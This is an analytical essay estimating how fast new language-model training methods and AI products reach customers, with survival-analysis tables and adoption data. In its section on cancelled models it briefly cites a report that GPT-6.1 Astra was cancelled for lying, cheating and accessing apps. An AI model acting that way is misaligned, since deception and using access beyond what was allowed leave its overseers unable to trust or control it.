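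Generative AI has spread unusually fast, measured by first use. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) found that 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. The internet had reached 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and the personal computer had reached 20% three years after the IBM PC came out. The gap was smaller at work, where 28% used generative AI, compared with about 25% who used computers three years after the IBM PC. Workplace use of generative AI was 41% by ChatGPT's third anniversary.

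These comparisons, like the method intervals, depend on the choice of starting date. Hobbyists could buy personal computers several years before IBM sold one, and developers could use GPT-3 more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Bick and colleagues count from the first mass-market product each time, which is reasonable and consistent. Their figures therefore measure only the stage after general availability, not the earlier laboratory work.

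### Whether agents can skip the slow part

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, which people often confuse. Invention is the development of a new method, such as a way of training language models. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, and it may require new habits, laws and forms of organisation.

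The method interval ends with innovation, before the stages that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow. They could accept that long-horizon RL will reach paying customers within months and still expect its effect on the economy to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which also meant retraining staff. This took around 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations and regulators can change only as fast as people can, however fast the models improve.

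They also dispute the comparison with the personal computer. Trying a chatbot is free, but a computer in 1984 was expensive, and its owner probably used it for many more hours. Generative AI might have spread more slowly if measured by hours of use. Allen's data give this some support. In late 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI, but fewer than a third of them used it every day.

The best reason to expect agents to spread faster than electric motors did is that they come as software, through accounts and devices that customers already have. A factory owner had to buy motors and knock down walls, while a company with ChatGPT Enterprise found Dots switched on by default. 鲍, in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*, describes ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users at the time as a natural way in for agents. OpenAI said in *1 million businesses putting ai to work* that companies' pilots are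 shorter when employees already know ChatGPT from home. The piece is advertising and gives no figures for this, but the claim is plausible, and the growth from 10 million to 35 million agent users in ten weeks is what one would expect if it were true.

A stronger version of the reply is that agents could reduce the need for reorganisation. An electric motor could not rearrange a factory, but an agent can use the programs, documents and message channels a company built for its staff. Users can already reach Dots through Slack and Teams. If an agent can take over a job much as a new employee would, the firm has less to change.

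This reply is convincing about access and first use, but much less so about handing over whole jobs. A firm that already has a subscription still has to decide what an agent may access or change, who checks its work and who is responsible for its mistakes. Even with good agents, the slowest human step may still limit how fast the work gets done, as with the software releases.

The Goldman Sachs survey shows that the use of agents lagged far behind their availability in August 2026, a month after ChatGPT Work came out. Among the small businesses that used AI, 86% used a chatbot but only 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Nearly all of these owners already had an account through which they could get an agent. Only 15% of all the businesses surveyed had fully integrated AI into their core operations, and about three-quarters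 of those using AI had no formal policy on how employees should use it.

The share of these owners using AI of any kind rose from 56% in 2024 to 86% in 2026. If adoption depends on existing channels, the share using agents should rise at least as steeply from 18% by the 2027 survey. Even that would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which would be in doubt only if full integration and the profits that McKinsey tracks began to rise at a similar speed.

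## Calculating a base rate from the cases

Five past cases suggest that a new training method has slightly less than an even chance of reaching ordinary paying customers within a year of its first public demonstration. With so few cases, the true chance could be far higher or lower. The chance is much higher if the year starts when outsiders first get to use a product, because the remaining wait is then usually only weeks.

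### Choosing what to compare with

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people forecast projects badly because they focus on the plan and ignore how similar projects turned out. Kahneman later described making this mistake himself. He and some colleagues expected to write a school textbook on decision-making in about two years. When he asked one of them how comparable teams had done, the colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The textbook ended up taking Kahneman's team eight years.

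The colleague's answer gave the chance of never finishing and the time taken by those who did finish, and a base rate for training methods needs both.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned Kahneman and Tversky's advice into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a set of similar past projects, works out how widely their results varied, and places the new project within that spread. In 2004 Flyvbjerg applied it to British transport schemes. Railway planners had to add 40% to their budget if they would accept a 50% risk of overspending, and 57% if they would accept only a 20% risk.

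Flyvbjerg had dozens of railways to compare, but only a handful of training methods for language models have gone from research result to product, and it isn't obvious which of them resemble long-horizon RL. A narrow class, such as extensions of reasoning RL, has one or two members. Widening the class to all new technologies would give thousands, but the adoption of steamships and electric motors is weak evidence of how quickly companies will adopt software that a developer can put into an existing product overnight.

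The best protection against survivorship bias is to choose cases by what people knew on the day of the demonstration, not by what happened afterwards.

### Sorting the cases by start and finish

Each row of the table uses its own start and end points, so waits are roughly comparable within a row but not between rows. Unfinished waits are counted up to 4 December 2026.

| What the forecaster follows | Start | Finish | Finished waits | Unfinished waits |
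|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | First public result or press report for a language model (for debate, the 2018 proposal) | Any generally available product that uses the method | AI feedback 7 months, reasoning RL 10, RLHF 28 | OpenAI's long-running training 6.5 months, unless GPT-6 Astra uses it; process rewards 43; debate 103 |
| Named models | First public result or report | General availability of the same model | GPT-5.5 30 days, GPT-6 Astra 33, o3 117 | OpenAI's long-running model 198 days, Claude Mythos Preview about 240, Gemini's gold-medal Deep Think 501, OpenAI's olympiad model 503 |
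| Agent products | First access for outsiders | Basic paid plan or all API developers | Ten products, 0 to about 180 days | None |
| Trained models | End of the main part of training | Release | DeepSeek-V3 under 2 months, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2 to 5, GPT-4 about 7 | Developers don't publish them |

Astra's 33 days run from 2 August to 4 September. On 2 August, SiliconANGLE (2026) covered Astra's solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On 4 September, according to Notebookcheck, the head of Codex at OpenAI wrote that the rollout had reached ChatGPT Plus.

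Pooling the rows would produce a meaningless number. The three finished methods and ten agent products have a median wait of 23 days, which is the wait for deep research. Adding a few more agent products would lower the median further, even if nothing about training methods changed.

The waits in the row of named models are probably longer than usual, because many ordinary models first become public on the day they go on sale and so never enter the row. Outsiders tend to hear about a model earlier when it has done something remarkable or when its developer has decided to hold it back.

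### The Kaplan–Meier estimate by hand

In 1958 the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a way to use waits that haven't ended. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The estimated share of cases still waiting after time t is

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over the observed times up to t.

The observed times are those at which at least one case finished. At each of them, n is the number of unfinished cases still under observation just beforehand, and d is the number that finished at that time, so 1 − d/n is the fraction that did not finish. Multiplying these fractions for all observed times up to t gives S(t), the share of cases that have not finished by time t. The share that have finished is 1 − S(t).

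The worked example uses five methods: RLHF, AI feedback, reasoning RL, process rewards and OpenAI's long-running training. Each method's first language-model result already improved something customers might pay for, such as the quality of summaries or the reliability of mathematics. Debate doesn't meet this criterion because its inventors meant it for supervising future systems. Excluding it is a judgement, and including it would lower the base rate.

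Suppose first that OpenAI's long-running training has not reached customers. It then drops out of the calculation at 6.5 months, because it has been observed for only that long. That leaves four methods in the calculation when the first one reaches customers in month 7.

| Month | Method that arrived | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | AI feedback | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | Reasoning RL | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
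| 28 | RLHF | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The estimated chance that a method reaches commercial use is therefore 50% within a year and 75% within 28 months. It stays at 75% after that because process rewards are the only remaining case.

With so few cases, a cruder calculation makes a useful check. Divide the number of arrivals by all the time that the methods spent waiting, finished or not:

3 / (7 + 10 + 28 + 6.5 + 43) = 3 / 94.5 = 0.0317 arrivals per month.

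If the chance of arriving is the same every month, the share that has arrived after t months is 1 − e^(−0.0317t). This is 32% after 12 months and 53% after 24. The 12-month figure is well below the Kaplan–Meier estimate because the rate spreads the arrivals evenly over time, whereas two of the three came between months 7 and 10. The two estimates are nearly equal at 24 months.

Both estimates are very uncertain. Two of the four methods with a full year of observation reached commercial use within that year, and the standard 95% range for two successes in four is 7% to 93%. Using the monthly rate instead, the 95% range for the chance of reaching commercial use within a year is 8% to 67%. This range is narrower only because the calculation assumes a constant monthly chance, which may be wrong.

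AI feedback reused most of RLHF's training pipeline, and OpenAI developed four of the five methods. Even these ranges assume the five cases are independent, so they overstate the strength of the evidence.

### Why unfinished cases have to stay in

Averaging only the methods that have already reached customers underestimates the typical time, because quick cases finish first. Suppose developers demonstrated ten methods a year ago, of which five take 6 months to reach customers and five take 30. The true average is 18 months, but averaging the finished cases today gives 6. Counting the unfinished five as 12 months each raises the estimate to 9 months, which is still too short.

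The same thing happens with the real cases. Without the two unfinished ones, the estimated chance of arriving within a year rises from 50% to 67%, and every remaining method arrives within 28 months. The simple rate more than doubles, from 0.0317 to 0.0667 a month. The estimates rise because the calculation no longer includes the months spent waiting for the two methods that had not arrived.

### Late models and cancelled models

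The Kaplan-Meier formula assumes that a case that drops out of observation has the same prospects as the cases that remain. This is reasonable for OpenAI's long-running training, which drops out at 6.5 months only because it is now December, but wrong for a model whose developer has cancelled it.

Suppose a company has four models. It releases one after a month, cancels another after two months, and releases the other two after three and four months. If a forecaster records the cancelled model as unfinished, the formula puts the share still waiting after four months at 3/4 × 1/2 × 0 = 0, which implies a 100% chance of release by then, although only 75% of the models were released. To get 75%, the forecaster has to count cancellation as a second way for a wait to end and keep the cancelled model in the total.

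One real case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, but recording that date as GPT-6.1's arrival would count a replacement as a late delivery.

The reported cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra may matter much less to customers than to forecasters. OpenAI's *Research* page lists the release of GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, one day after the reported cancellation, with "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's API token price. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October. The cancellation should therefore count only in forecasts about GPT-6.1 Astra itself.

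Outsiders often can't tell whether the four unsold models in the earlier table are still awaiting release or have been cancelled, because developers seldom announce that they have retired an experimental model. If none of the four ever goes on sale under any arrangement, only three of the seven named models will have been sold, or three of eight if GPT-6.1 Astra is included.

### OpenAI's long-running model: 198 days or 106

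OpenAI's *Research* page dates the long-running model's result on the Erdős geometry problem to 20 May 2026. If OpenAI had still not released the model by 4 December, the wait had lasted 198 days, with no known release date.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, 106 days after the geometry result. If Astra uses the same kind of training, customers began to get the method that day, even though the geometry model stayed inside the company. General availability followed on day 107. Plus subscribers could use Astra in ChatGPT Work and Codex, but Notebookcheck found that they needed a Pro plan to use it in ordinary chat. That restriction hardly matters here, because OpenAI built Work and Codex for long tasks.

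OpenAI has said that it trained the geometry model for long-running work. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research in pre-training, RL and alignment. The post also says that Astra keeps better track of the original request as a task changes, and that in Codex the model can keep notes when a session outgrows the amount of text it can consider at once. These abilities would help with long jobs. OpenAI had reported a similar problem with losing track of requests in the geometry model, which forgot instructions.

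The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI designed Astra to be far better at long-running tasks than anything the company had shipped. The report also said that Altman had shown the model to politicians and regulators in Washington.

OpenAI has not said whether Astra descends from the geometry model, whether the two share a training method, or how much of Astra's persistence comes from RL. There is some reason to think they are different models. The mathematician Thomas Bloom compared Astra's ten results with the May result, and SiliconANGLE attributed the May result to "an internal OpenAI model" without connecting it to Astra. Axios reported that Astra came from OpenAI's largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 processors. The two could still share a training method, because a company can use the same RL method on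 different base models.

Astra seems more likely than not to use some version of the method, because OpenAI would have had little reason to leave it out of a flagship meant for long tasks. But Astra may not have been the first product to use it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the model behind ChatGPT Work, 50 days after the geometry result, and has not described how it trained that model for long projects either. If Astra does use the method, customers waited at most 107 days after the May announcement.

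The geometry model itself looks much less likely to go on sale. In the row of named models, the four that were not on sale after 117 days are still not on sale, and together they have waited about 970 days beyond that point. When no event has occurred in a total time T, statisticians use 3/T as an approximate upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence. Here the limit is about 0.0031 a day, which means at most a 24% chance of release over the next 90 days, and the best guess is lower. The calculation generously assumes that all four models are still candidates for sale.

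### Probabilities for a new method

The next table gives the probability that a new training method reaches general availability within a given time of its first public demonstration. These probabilities are an original calculation from the five methods, not a published forecast. If Astra counts, a fourth method reaches general availability, at 3.5 months. In that case, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of methods not yet generally available falls successively to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the simple rate rises to 4 / 91.5, or 0.0437 per month.

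| Time since demonstration | Kaplan–Meier, Astra counts | Kaplan–Meier, Astra doesn't count | Simple rate, Astra counts | Simple rate, Astra doesn't count | Average, to the nearest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 0% | 12% | 9% | 5% |
| 6 months | 20% | 0% | 23% | 17% | 15% |
| 12 months | 60% | 50% | 41% | 32% | 45% |
| 24 months | 60% | 50% | 65% | 53% | 55% |

None of the five methods arrived that quickly, which is why the estimates are zero, but a future one might. Astra missed the three-month mark by only about two weeks. The simple rate gives small but positive chances in the early months, so averaging the two estimates roughly corrects for the small sample.

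Averaging all four columns also gives equal weight to the two views of Astra. The one-year chance is about 50% if Astra counts and about 41% if it doesn't, so OpenAI's silence about the link matters less to the general base rate than to the history of this one method.

A 55% chance within two years may look low for long-horizon RL, which already has products and customers waiting for it. One of the five methods is RLHF, which OpenAI first applied to a language model nine months before it had any way to sell one. A forecaster who expects no such delay for long-horizon RL can subtract those nine months, shortening RLHF's wait from 28 months to 19. If Astra counts, this raises the two-year Kaplan–Meier estimate from 60% to 80% and leaves the one-year estimate at 60%.

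### Which choices change the answer most

The next table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time. Every row uses the Kaplan–Meier estimate, and the rows about methods count Astra unless noted otherwise.

| Choice | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five methods, Astra counts | 0% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| *Different cases* | | | | |
| Add debate | 0% | 17% | 50% | 50% |
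| Leave out process rewards | 0% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Assume o1 used process rewards | 0% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| *Different start dates* | | | | |
| First paper on the method from anyone | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| OpenAI's first internal result for reasoning RL | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| OpenAI's official announcement of reasoning RL | 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| *Different weight for 2026* | | | | |
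| Leave out the long-running training | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Count it three times | 0% | 43% | 71% | 71% |
| *Different thing to follow* | | | | |
| Named models, from first public evidence | 29% | 43% | 43% | Unknown |
| Agent products, from first outside access | 80–90% | About 100% | 100% | 100% |

The internal start date for reasoning RL is mid-2023, based on *An Alien Mind* by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). He writes that a project called RLSlow then produced the first results that made the company confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. That was about 14 or 15 months before o1-preview, while counting from the press reports gives ten months. Pachocki's account is first-hand, unlike the press reports, but he wrote it three years later and gave only an approximate date.

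Pachocki's date is probably the best measure of how long the work took, but an outsider forecasting in 2023 would not have learned of the result until November. The date of the first internal success is unknown for the other methods, so using his date would measure reasoning RL from a different kind of starting point than the rest.

No single choice clearly has the largest effect on the estimates for methods. At one year, the estimate ranges from 50% to 75% depending on the cases, from 40% to 60% depending on the start date, and from 50% to 71% depending on the weight given to 2026. With five cases, moving one across a deadline changes the estimate by 20 percentage points. At six months, however, the weight given to 2026 matters most, because OpenAI's long-running training is the only method that could have reached commercial use by then, unless the count for reasoning RL starts from OpenAI's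 official announcement.

The safety delays of 2026 have little effect on forecasts of a year or more. Adding 50 days, the time between GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation and its replacement, to the waits for RLHF, AI feedback and reasoning RL would leave every figure in the first row unchanged, since reasoning RL would still arrive within 12 months. A three-month delay would push reasoning RL past 12 months and cut the one-year estimate from 60% to 40%. Cancelling every product that used a new method would affect a forecast far more than delays of this length.

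Starting the count at first outside access makes by far the biggest difference. It raises the estimated chance of general availability within three months from zero to between 80% and 90%, depending on the exact day in December when Plus subscribers got Dots. These figures are slightly too high, because all ten agent products eventually opened to ordinary customers, and the sample leaves out any that a company quietly dropped during testing.

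Until a developer gives the first outsiders access to a product, most of the uncertainty is about whether and when it will let anyone outside use the method. A forecaster should therefore revise the estimate sharply when that happens.
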